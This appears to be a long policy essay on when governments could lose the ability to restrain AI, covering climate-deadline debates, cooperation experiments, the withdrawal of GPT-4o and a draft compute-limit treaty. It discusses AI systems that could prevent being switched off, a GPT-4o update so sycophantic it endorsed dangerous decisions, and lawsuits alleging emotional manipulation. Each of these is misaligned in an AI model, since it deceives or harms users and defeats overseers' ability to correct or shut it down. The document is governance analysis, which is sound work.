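Any date this formula gave for AI today would therefore mostly reflect the guesses put into it. The formula is still useful for comparing interventions. In the climate case, preparing to cut emissions faster delays the point of no return by a decade. By the same logic, governments could delay the point of no return for AI by drafting a treaty and testing its inspections before they need it.

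### The dispute over deadlines

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, reported that warming would probably reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. Newspapers took the early end of that range and announced that the world had 12 years to avoid catastrophe. School strikes spread around the world, and the British parliament declared a climate emergency.

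*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) asked the IPCC to challenge this deadline publicly and described how it came about. In 1992 governments promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. Researchers and officials later expressed the danger as a temperature, then the temperature as a carbon budget, then the budget as the number of years until it runs out.

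One of their objections is that a deadline encourages people to extend it. Officials who are about to miss the target can redefine success so that the temperature may exceed the limit for a while, provided it comes back down. They can also gain time with solar geoengineering, which cools the planet without reducing the carbon dioxide in the air. The cooling then has to continue indefinitely unless someone removes huge amounts of carbon. In the calculation by Aengenheyster and colleagues, promising to remove carbon late in the century gives today's politicians six to ten more years to act, which makes the promise tempting.

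Asayama and colleagues also worry that leaders could use the language of a last chance to justify authoritarian measures, and that people rushing to meet one number may neglect whether a policy is fair. The warning mostly reaches people who are already worried, and alienates others. Finally, a deadline suggests sudden damage, but climate damage is more likely to come gradually or intermittently. When the date passes and the world looks much the same, the public may stop believing climate scientists.

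Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) looked back at an earlier deadline, set in a 2017 essay in which seven prominent figures in climate policy gave the world three years to meet a list of targets. They wrote that if emissions continued to rise after 2020, or even stayed level, the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable". When the three years ended, campaigners had to explain why people should continue to try.

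Some of this criticism applies more to a countdown clock than to a calculated point of no return. The clock shows when the budget will run out at current emissions, while the calculated date is when a particular plan stops being good enough. The table above has a later date for anyone willing to act faster or accept more risk, although a newspaper headline has room for only one date. Missing 2035 would rule out the moderate plan at 67%, but the fast plan would remain open for another ten years.

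Deadlines also have defenders. In Utrecht University's *Deadline for climate action*, Henk Dijkstra, who co-wrote the paper, says he hopes a deadline will give politicians a sense of urgency. The news site ENN quotes Aengenheyster as saying that information about time is very useful in the debate. Dierickx (2019), replying to Asayama on a personal blog in *Climate Deadline or No Climate Deadline?*, adds that protest movements and international negotiations are already built around a temperature target, and sees little reason to work against it. Asayama and colleagues themselves accept that the deadline may have increased urgency, and cite the youth movement as evidence.

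Neither side measured whether deadlines make governments do more. The critics only listed plausible mechanisms, and the growth of a protest movement does not show that emissions fell. Experiments can test the narrower question of whether people cooperate better when they know exactly where the danger begins.

### Games with a hidden threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and divided them into groups of ten. Each student received €11 to play with, and could use it to buy up to 20 poker chips for a joint project. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip that anyone contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. (The students also had €20 that they could not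 spend on chips, so that nobody would go home in debt.)

The instructions did not mention the climate. Each player first proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding. After everyone had seen the proposals and pledges, the players made their real contributions simultaneously and anonymously.

In the basic version, the threshold was 150 chips and everyone knew it. If all ten players contribute 15 chips each, every player pays €6, gets €7.50 back from the project and avoids the loss. A player who left out her five expensive chips would save €5 but lose €15, because the group would miss the threshold. If she trusts the others to contribute, it is in her own interest to contribute too. Economists call this a coordination game.

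In another version, a computerised spinning wheel chose the threshold after the players had contributed, and any value from 100 to 200 was equally likely. One more chip then reduces the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the usual €0.05 return, a player gains €0.20 from a chip that costs her €1. The ten players together gain €2, so the group benefits if she buys it, but she does better by keeping her money. This turns the coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's self-interest leads to a result that is bad for all of them.

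The same arithmetic predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the possible thresholds span *R* chips, an expensive chip is worth 15/*R* + 0.05 euros to the player who buys it. This covers the price of €1 only if *R* is no more than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with three narrower ranges and reused two sets of results from the first experiment for comparison. Ten groups played each version.

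| Threshold in chips | Loss per player | Experiment | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Average group contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 2012 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 2012 | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| 145 to 155 | €15 | 2014 | 4 of 10 | 153.5 |
| 140 to 160 | €15 | 2014 | 0 of 10 | 117.4 |
| 135 to 165 | €15 | 2014 | 0 of 10 | 112.9 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 2012 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
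| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 2012 | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

Uncertainty about where the threshold lay led groups to fail, while uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. When the threshold was exactly 150, only two groups failed, each because a single player contributed far less than promised. When it could fall anywhere from 100 to 200, even the group with the lowest risk in the 2012 experiment had an 80% chance of the loss, and every group suffered the loss after the wheel was spun.

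The break came about where the theory predicted. With a range of ten chips, four groups removed the risk completely and the other six faced a 30% to 80% chance of loss. With a range of 20 chips, no group avoided the loss, although one came within a single chip of the lowest possible threshold. Players also kept their pledges less often as the threshold became more uncertain. When the threshold was certain, 98% contributed at least what they had pledged, compared with 55% for the range of 140 to 160 and 18% for the range of 100 to 200.

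When the threshold was known only to be between 100 and 200 chips, the group's best choice was to contribute 200 and be safe, but the players contributed about half as much as they did when the threshold was certain. Uncertainty about where the danger lies is a good reason to act early, as some writers advise governments to do about AI, but in these games it led people to contribute less.

### From students to states and laboratories

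Later studies broadly support the main result, though they use different games. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment with 240 people at an Australian university, who played in groups of six. The game lasted ten rounds, so players could see whether the others kept their promises. Each player started with $40 and could contribute up to $4 per round. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240.

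Large uncertainty undermined cooperation again. In two versions, the experimenters unexpectedly narrowed the range halfway through, as a scientific early warning might. Narrowing it to $84–$156 was not enough, while narrowing it to $108–$132 increased cooperation and made the loss less likely, but not reliably. This result is less encouraging for forecasters than that of the one-round games, because even good information may arrive after trust has broken down.

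According to Hurlstone and colleagues, people still cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none. They also describe an earlier experiment in which requiring groups to reach an intermediate target by the middle of the game modestly improved their chances of reaching the final one. This is some evidence for interim deadlines, at least when the final threshold is known. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reviews studies in which players did not even know the probabilities of the possible thresholds. Some found that this made matters worse, and others found no significant difference.

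Cooperation collapsed in these games when the experimenters changed only what players knew about the threshold, so that change, rather than the players' character or culture, explains the difference. But these results don't establish how likely two governments are to agree on a halt to AI development, because the players were mostly students with small sums at stake, and all had the same money and choices. The samples were also small, at ten groups per version, and the fall from eight successful groups to four, for example, was not statistically significant.

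Some differences make the real problem look easier. Governments can negotiate for years, inspect each other and punish cheating, and only a few countries may matter for the most advanced AI. Barrett and Dannenberg expected groups of ten to find cooperation harder than smaller groups would. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* similarly argues that large emitters such as China and the United States would have good reason to act if they knew where the threshold was and each were confident that enough others would act.

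Other differences make it look harder. In the games, everybody knew that a threshold existed, and crossing it hurt all players equally. Some AI developers doubt that AI has such a threshold. A state or company may also expect a large reward for getting closest to it, whereas no student could win a prize by contributing least. If the leader in a race expects to gain power over the others, learning exactly where the danger begins might encourage it to go right up to that point.

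Better forecasts may therefore not be enough. The climate date also would not have the same effect as a known threshold, because governments chose the 2 °C target and crossing it would not trigger a sudden loss like the €15 one. In his theoretical work, Barrett argues that the threat of catastrophe enforces an agreement when the threshold is known. But he told Climate Central, a climate reporting organisation, that scientists will never reduce the uncertainty about the real threshold to nearly zero.

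Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that governments create the penalty themselves. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. A country that loses more from these restrictions than it gains by ignoring the treaty will want to join, provided it expects others to join. An agreement on AI could work similarly, for example by denying advanced chips to countries that refuse to take part. Its members would not have to agree on where the point of no return lies, but they would need to control enough of the chip supply for exclusion to hurt.

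## Unable or unwilling to switch AI off, and the withdrawal of GPT-4o

A treaty backed by control of the chip supply helps only if governments want to use it. Gabriel Alfour, who co-founded the AI safety start-up Conjecture and advises the AI policy non-profit ControlAI, thinks people may stop wanting to stop AI while they still can. He distinguished two points of no return in *AI timelines and points of no return* in October 2025. The hard point comes when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to prevent humanity from turning them off. The soft point comes when people have AI systems they will not want to turn off, for example because the systems are too intertwined with the economy, the armed forces, geopolitics or romantic relationships.

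Alfour believes the soft point is quite likely to come first and is roughly as irrecoverable as the hard one. He also thinks people underrate it, especially in the rationalist communities around forums such as LessWrong.

The hard point is the technical version of the problem. The soft point mixes the economic and political versions, and Alfour describes it in two ways. In one, people do not want to turn the systems off. In the other, the systems could in theory be turned off, but there is not enough "geopolitical will" left to do it. Either can be true without the other. Most voters in a country might want AI out of the armed forces, but their government might lack the geopolitical will to remove it for fear of a rival. A determined government might also ban AI companions against the wishes of millions of citizens who love them.

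Alfour argues that some smaller chances have already gone. He says a single member of the G20 group of major economies could once conceivably have made it a national priority to ban the development of superintelligence and its precursors, and any Western country could have decided to fight the big technology companies and lead the others. He now finds it hard to conceive of a country acting alone and leading in this way. A parliament can still pass such a ban, so his claim is about whether any government would try.

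### Which point comes first

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a reason to doubt Alfour's order in *My AI Opinions*. He estimates the "diffusion gap", the time between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it does half of them. Companies have to adopt the technology, get past regulations and train it for particular tasks, which Alexander considers very hard. He puts a 25% chance on a gap of less than three years and a 50% chance on less than ten. Beyond that, he expects other changes to make the question obsolete.

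If the gap is long, the hard point might come first, because AI developers might build a system that can resist being switched off at a time when most offices could still manage without AI.

Alfour's order could still hold if AI spreads slowly, though, because a society may become unwilling to withdraw AI long before AI does half of the society's work. That unwillingness could arise if just the armed forces and the payment system relied on AI, or if weak AIs were as profitable as those in Kokotajlo's second example. The order therefore depends on where AI spreads as well as how fast, and neither Alfour nor Alexander has a measure of when dependence becomes too strong to reverse.

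### Political will that comes and goes

The main objection came from a reader of Alfour's essay, who pointed out that geopolitical will can fluctuate. Governments may have no will to stop AI now, gain it in a few years and lose it again. It is hard to see how a lack of will that can be reversed could mark a point of no return.

Alfour asked for scenarios in which a country would act alone, and the reader supplied several:

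- Xi Jinping decides that superintelligence has to be stopped, orders a secret study of how to do it, then demands negotiations and threatens nuclear war.
- AI ruins the labour market, the state does too little for the people who lose their income, and voters elect a party that opposes AI. Politicians already in office might also change sides under the pressure. The reader's main doubt was about time, since four years between elections is very long by the standards of AI.
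- Military officers seize power with a promise to stop AI.
- An AI executive takes over a nuclear-armed country with the help of a specialised system, then freezes further development.

The reader admitted that none of these is pleasant and none is sure to work, since a small group might still build superintelligence somewhere. The scenarios show that political will could return, but are much weaker evidence that it would return in time or achieve anything.

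Alfour conceded that he had written the definition badly. He meant an irreversible state in which everything is "so captive that there's not really any independent will to govern left", not a year in which nobody happens to want regulation.

The difference would show after an accident, such as an AI system causing a blackout that kills hundreds of people. In a country whose government is merely uninterested in regulation, newspapers investigate, the opposition demands a ban and the government may give way. In a captive country, newspapers depend on money from AI companies, the ministry analyses the blackout using models from the company that built the system, and both main parties need that company's donations. Both countries could still switch the system off, but in the captive one nobody with influence is in a position to demand it.

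Alfour's worry about institutions is broader than AI. In Clearer Thinking's podcast episode *Is AI going to ruin everything?* (2025), he said that institutions decay unless people work to maintain them, and that bigger ones decay faster. Western countries still run on constitutions written when people travelled by horse. He attributed this to a lack of the ambition that produced those constitutions, not to a lack of intelligence or science. One of his remedies is to give every law and institution an expiry date, so that somebody has to decide to renew it.

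Alfour's reply saves the concept but makes it hard to apply. Before the blackout, the uninterested country and the captive one look the same, because neither is regulating AI, and he gives no test for telling them apart. A claim that the will to regulate has gone for good could always be refuted by its return, while anyone who predicts its return can always ask for more time.

A second answer to the objection doesn't depend on captive institutions. In the earlier example, governments must start a treaty by 2032 for it to work by 2035. Suppose that AI systems can resist being switched off from 2035. If governments lose interest in 2030 and recover it in 2033, their will has fluctuated as the objection says, but they are still too late. Their last real chance was in 2030. A temporary loss of will can be as final as the hard point if it lasts longer than the time left to act. Nobody could have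 known in 2031 that the last chance had passed, because interest could still have returned in time to save the treaty.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

One reader of the essay suggested that the soft point had clearly already passed. Another mentioned GPT-4o, which OpenAI discontinued and then revived because the public liked it.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. It handled text, images and sound, and many users loved its relaxed, warm way of talking. In April 2025 an update made it so agreeable that it went along with plainly dangerous decisions, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) recounts this in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a history of the campaign to save the model.

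When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that removing several older models at once confused users and disrupted their work. Many users asked for GPT-4o back during a question-and-answer session that Altman held on Reddit. OpenAI changed course within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and restored GPT-4o for paying users. Altman said the company would monitor its use before deciding how long to keep the older models.

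Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week of the removal. More than 33% described the chatbot as more than a tool, and 22% spoke of it as a companion, according to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires* (2026). People who were upset had more reason to post, so these figures are more representative of the protesters than of ChatGPT's users in general.

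In late September, users noticed that when they raised emotional or sensitive subjects with GPT-4o, a different model answered. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said this was a safety measure. It was milder than removing GPT-4o, and OpenAI kept it despite a new petition. Families had begun suing the company in August, and seven more lawsuits in November alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions in long conversations.

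On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model earlier because some paying users preferred its conversational style and needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. Since then, it had given GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and let users adjust the models' warmth. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

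Users protested again. An older petition passed 20,000 signatures, subscribers posted proof that they had cancelled, and some fans in China wrote to OpenAI's investors. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. On 28 February more than 30 people held a vigil outside its headquarters in San Francisco, with several hundred paper cranes. By 11 October the petition had 23,930 signatures.

The February retirement covered only some uses of GPT-4o. Business and education customers could keep it in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Outside developers could still connect their own software to it through OpenAI's API. The oldest API version was due to close on 23 October 2026, and OpenAI will shut down the remaining standard text versions on 14 January 2027, 17 months after the first removal. OpenAI was in no hurry, though, and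 its rules allow faster shutdowns for safety reasons.

### What the 0.1% leaves out

For every 100 million people who use ChatGPT in a day, 0.1% is 100,000 people. The percentage also understates how popular the model was among those who could choose it. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers could select older models at the time. If one user in 20 paid (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Campaigners added that ChatGPT had kept switching people to GPT-5 automatically for months, so anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to switch back by hand.

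Even 2% would be a small minority. But a company can reduce the use of a model by hiding it in a menu or charging for it, and OpenAI's figure does not separate people who had lost interest from people who had lost access. This is rather encouraging for anyone who wants to withdraw an AI system in future, because gradually reducing its use may make the final step much easier.

### Weak evidence about giving up AI

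OpenAI could have kept GPT-4o switched off in August, but it brought the model back because customers objected. Six months later it withdrew the model despite similar objections, so it had not passed even a soft point of no return for this correction. The August retreat was also easy, since OpenAI only had to offer a model it still possessed to people who were paying for it. Giving in under those conditions does not show that the company would have been unable to hold out.

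Several things had changed by February. Users had two weeks' warning, the newer models had become friendlier, and the lawsuits had given OpenAI a reason to withdraw GPT-4o, although the company did not mention them in its announcement. The case can't show which change mattered most, since they all happened at the same time.

Users also had alternatives to GPT-4o. ChatGPT moved their old conversations to newer models, and its voice and image features continued to run on models closely related to GPT-4o. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users built their own substitutes. Users lost a particular companion or a familiar way of working, which was painful for some, but they did not have to live without AI. A hospital that had replaced staff with AI would have no such substitute if every model were shut down.

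Alfour's claim about relationships gets a little support, because some people grieved for a chatbot and campaigned for it for more than a year, which few would do for a spreadsheet program. Similar protests continue. OpenAI announced on 10 November 2026 that it would retire ChatGPT's Standard Voice Mode on 11 December, and *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) says that customers depend on it for work, education and accessibility. But about 24,000 signatures did not keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so attachment on this scale falls far short of a soft point.

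In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, or at least to promise not to delete them. According to 量子位, OpenAI has not responded. If OpenAI published the weights, it could still remove the model from ChatGPT, but not from other people's computers. Users' affection for the model would have helped create a technical obstacle to shutting it down, which would remain after the affection faded.

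The biggest difference from Alfour's soft point is that OpenAI, which controlled the switch, wanted to withdraw GPT-4o, partly to concentrate on the models that most people used. At the soft point, the people who control the switch want to leave the system on. A closer test would be a government ordering the withdrawal of a profitable model that its developer, the armed forces and most of its users want to keep.

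## How governments could lose the option to restrain AI

A government that orders the withdrawal of a profitable model needs a way to enforce the order. In *The Closing Window* (June 2026), Peter Barnett asks whether governments will still have one if they decide, some years from now, that AI development has become too dangerous. He lists fifteen developments that would make restraint harder, in some cases effectively impossible.

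*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) says that the default course of events has a high likelihood of catastrophe, including human extinction. According to a *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the paper compared four ways the world could respond and found only one without an unacceptably high risk. In that one, humanity builds an "off switch", meaning the ability to monitor and restrict AI development, and then probably uses it. MIRI, where Barnett works, takes a very pessimistic view of AI.

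*The Closing Window* deals only with the first half of that plan. Malo Bourgon of MIRI explained the difference between the two halves in testimony to Canadian members of parliament, published on openparliament.ca. He said a country can build an off switch without shutting down all AI development, because the switch is only a capability. A government that finds MIRI's forecast far too pessimistic might still want that capability as a precaution.

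Governments keep the option to restrain AI, in Barnett's sense, if they could still impose sufficient restrictions once they came to believe that further work on the most advanced models posed unacceptable risks. Barnett describes a particular set of rules for doing this. He doesn't quantify the risk governments would accept, but he has cautious governments in mind, and he says some of the measures are less useful to governments that would settle for much less assurance.

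The restrictions have to stop what Barnett calls catastrophically dangerous models. These are models that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to develop another model that could, or be modified to do either. A model that is harmless in conversation but very good at AI research would therefore count.

### The rules that governments would enforce

Barnett takes his rules from a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In that paper, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that limits training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) already contained a draft treaty for a global limit.

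| Training run | Rule in the 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The ban starts slightly below the amount of compute used to train some strong models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute produces a dangerous model, and because better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same compute. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but developers can't confidently predict a model's abilities before they train it.

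Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴.

People could go on using existing models, which makes the rules much less painful than a ban on AI. The rules are also easier to enforce, because a few chips are enough to run a model and inspectors wouldn't have to find every small cluster. This works only if no existing model is catastrophically dangerous. If one were, inspectors would have to monitor small clusters too. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around 1,000 gigabytes, and the draft treaty allows an unmonitored cluster 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, so a model of that size would fit on one.

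### Fifteen pathways

Barnett sorts the fifteen developments, which he calls pathways, into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Governments can't track existing chips; they can't track new production | Somebody subverts the monitoring of chips |
| Training limits | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less training compute | Developers train across many small clusters; research restrictions fail | |
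| Dangerous models | A developer trains one; somebody releases one; one operates autonomously | | |
| Politics | | Society depends on AI or supports it; geopolitical changes | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules |

Barnett judges five pathways almost impossible to reverse, six difficult and four reversible. One rating looks too mild, because he rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse but writes elsewhere in the paper that a wide spread of hardware "might be effectively irreversible".

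The pathways also affect each other, so a reversible one can do permanent damage. If a company fools the inspectors in its data centre, the inspectors can replace their equipment once they find out, but by then the company may have trained a catastrophically dangerous model. All three pathways that involve such models are almost impossible to reverse, mainly because nobody can prove that every copy of a model is gone.

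### Finding the chips

New chips are easier to control than existing ones because so few companies and factories produce them. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC has about 90% of the market for the advanced processors inside them. Probably only two or three factories support the process TSMC uses for most of these processors. ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines the factories need, and two or three companies make most of the specialized memory that AI chips use. These figures date from 2025, and China is building its own supply chain. But manufacturing methods have historically taken decades to mature, so Barnett doesn't expect anyone to replace the large factories soon.

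Chips are harder to track once they have been sold. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025. The tenfold range gives some idea of how hard it is for outsiders to count chips that leave no sales records. Barnett cites more recent cases. In March 2026, CNN reported that the co-founder of a technology company had been charged with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Chips also spread legally. In May, Reuters reported that the United States had cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to ten Chinese firms.

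Most of the world's AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres, but the danger depends on the absolute number of chips that governments miss. By the draft treaty's figures, 100,000 H100s could reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, but they would be hard to hide because the chips alone would draw 70 megawatts. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need 12 days, and one of 100 chips about four months. Scher and colleagues are unsure how easily governments could find a cluster of 1,000 chips, and think that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Clusters of a few hundred chips are therefore the hardest to deal with, because they could break the ban within months but are small enough to hide.

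Finding chip clusters also takes time. Under the draft treaty's timetable, governments start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, more than 1,000 by day 10, and more than 100 by day 100. They need two years to register the rest. One article of the draft requires states to gather all covered clusters within 120 days, which looks too short given that timetable. Governments have to prepare in advance to meet the early dates, because inspectors need to know where to go on the first day.

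An honest government would still have to convince its rivals that it has hidden nothing. Barnett expects this to be particularly difficult for military data centres, which governments may refuse to open. States that see a ban coming might also stockpile chips to keep some unmonitored capacity.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check what the chips are being used for. They could install cameras and measure power use. They could also limit the connections between chips, since training currently needs much faster connections than running a model does. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would be less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues expect them to take another two to five years to develop. If states didn't trust any of these methods, they could switch the chips off and let their rivals confirm it. Barnett calls this a last resort because people would lose the benefits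 of existing AI too.

### Training below the limit

Governments could find every large cluster and still fail to prevent dangerous training if developers no longer needed large clusters. Developers might instead use distributed training, in which many separate clusters train a single model over the internet. Each cluster might be small enough to escape monitoring. Barnett points out that frontier companies still publish methods for this, and he cites a group that reported training a model with 72 billion weights over the internet in 2026.

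Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing the permitted size of clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or having intelligence agencies search for the people involved. But lower limits would bring more private owners under surveillance, and competent adversaries might disguise their traffic.

Better algorithms create a more general problem. Every year, better training methods and data reduce the compute developers need to reach the same level of ability. Barnett quotes estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. If this continued long enough, a single consumer graphics card might be enough to train a dangerous model, and governments can't realistically inspect every home computer.

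### A worked example

The range from 3 to 60 makes an enormous difference to the point of no return. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes *G* times as much compute as an unmonitored cluster can provide, and that the requirement falls by a factor of *r* every year. An unmonitored cluster will be sufficient after

*T* = ln *G* / ln *r* years.

If the restraint regime takes *L* years to build, governments have to start within *T* − *L* years. The table uses *G* = 1,000 and *L* = 3.

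| Fall in required compute per year | Gap closes in | Last date to start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 14.7 years | 11.7 years from now |
| 3 times | 6.3 years | 3.3 years from now |
| 10 times | 3.0 years | Today |
| 60 times | 1.7 years | 1.3 years ago |

The example rests on five assumptions:

1. The gap of 1,000 is invented. It would fit a dangerous model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP and an owner who can run 16 H100s for two years, but nobody knows what a dangerous model needs.
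2. The three years are also invented, although they are similar to the lead times in the draft treaty.
3. Algorithms improve at a constant rate and help small clusters as much as large ones.
4. Unmonitored clusters don't get faster.
5. Algorithmic progress stops on the day the regime takes effect. If it only slows down, governments need to start earlier.

The formula also shows which measures gain the most time. Governments could reduce the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 chips to one, which would widen the gap by a factor of 16. That would gain them two and a half years if the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, but only eight months if it falls by a factor of 60. If they instead prepare well enough to build the regime in one year rather than three, they gain two years at any rate of progress. At the faster rate, this moves their last date to start from 1.3 years ago to eight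 months from now.

### Which rate is right

The low figure in Barnett's range comes from Ho and colleagues' study of models from 2012 to 2023, which covered only the first stage of training. The high figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 that includes the later stages. For each level of ability, its author fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with the least compute. A weighted average of these lines gives 60 times a year, and their median gives 16. The author's forecast for the following year is about 20 times, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

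Anson Ho, who led the earlier study, has also raised his estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he guesses tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Companies rarely publish how much compute they use, and they can prepare a model for well-known tests without making it much better at anything else. If his best guess is right, the governments in the example have to start today.

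Other results suggest governments have longer. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates only a 1.6-fold improvement each year, but it holds the data and model size fixed. Ho thinks better data may account for most of the improvement, so Gundlach and Ho are measuring rather different things.

The third assumption in the example is doubtful too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, tested important innovations on small training runs. At small scales, these innovations could account for less than a 100-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold overall. At that pace, a 1,000-fold gap would take more than 16 years to close. This gives governments little reassurance about small clusters, because the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and sixteen H100s, a "small" cluster under the treaty,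 can perform a million times as much in two years.

The 60-fold figure also describes how quickly developers catch up with abilities that some model already has. One method is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. If no large laboratory had yet trained a dangerous model, the owner of a small cluster would have none to learn from and might progress more slowly. A ban on large training runs would then also delay progress in small ones.

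Progress could also speed up. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, reduced the compute requirement about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years' progress at the slower rate. If AI systems took over AI research, as Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses, they might improve software so fast that hardware limits no longer mattered. These uncertainties make the table a poor forecast, but it does show that the published estimates are compatible with a deadline a decade away or one that has already passed.

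### Stopping the research

A compute limit loses its effect as algorithms improve, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research. Their draft would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, distributed training that would escape monitoring, and more efficient AI chips. Researchers could still work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues describe the restriction as controversial and normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative.

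Few people would need close supervision. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress. About 70,000 people attend the main conferences. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. After the Cold War, an international centre founded in 1994 kept Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work so that they would not take their knowledge elsewhere.

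Research on algorithms leaves fewer physical traces than a data centre, however. Barnett worries that researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments might run secret programmes. Suspicion of such programmes could cause trouble even if none existed, since each government has to convince the others that it has none. Rules for human researchers would also achieve much less once AI systems could do the research.

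The compute limits might help enforce the research ban. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review of past advances and some small tests, which found that researchers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest advances. People who broke the ban would have trouble testing their best ideas on 16 chips. But this is a historical pattern, and discoveries that need less compute remain possible.

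### Political pathways

Governments may have all the technical means they need to restrain AI and still fail to use them, because of growing dependence on AI and the influence of AI companies. The people who run these companies tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI and stand to gain enormously from it, so Barnett expects them to lobby against restraint. He cites a report by the campaign group Public Citizen that one in four federal lobbyists in the United States now works on AI. Companies could also use their own models to persuade the public.

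Restraint by one country would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Each government would also want to inspect the other's most sensitive sites. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar inspections despite their mutual distrust, and the START I nuclear treaty led to hundreds of them in its first few years. But those two countries already had nuclear weapons and understood what they could do, whereas many officials doubt that superintelligence is possible.

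Enforcement could go as far as military force against a country that broke the rules. Barnett expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own companies would also act against other countries. This is plausible when two superpowers face a small country, but less plausible when one nuclear power would have to attack the other. A war between the United States and China would also make an agreement nearly impossible.

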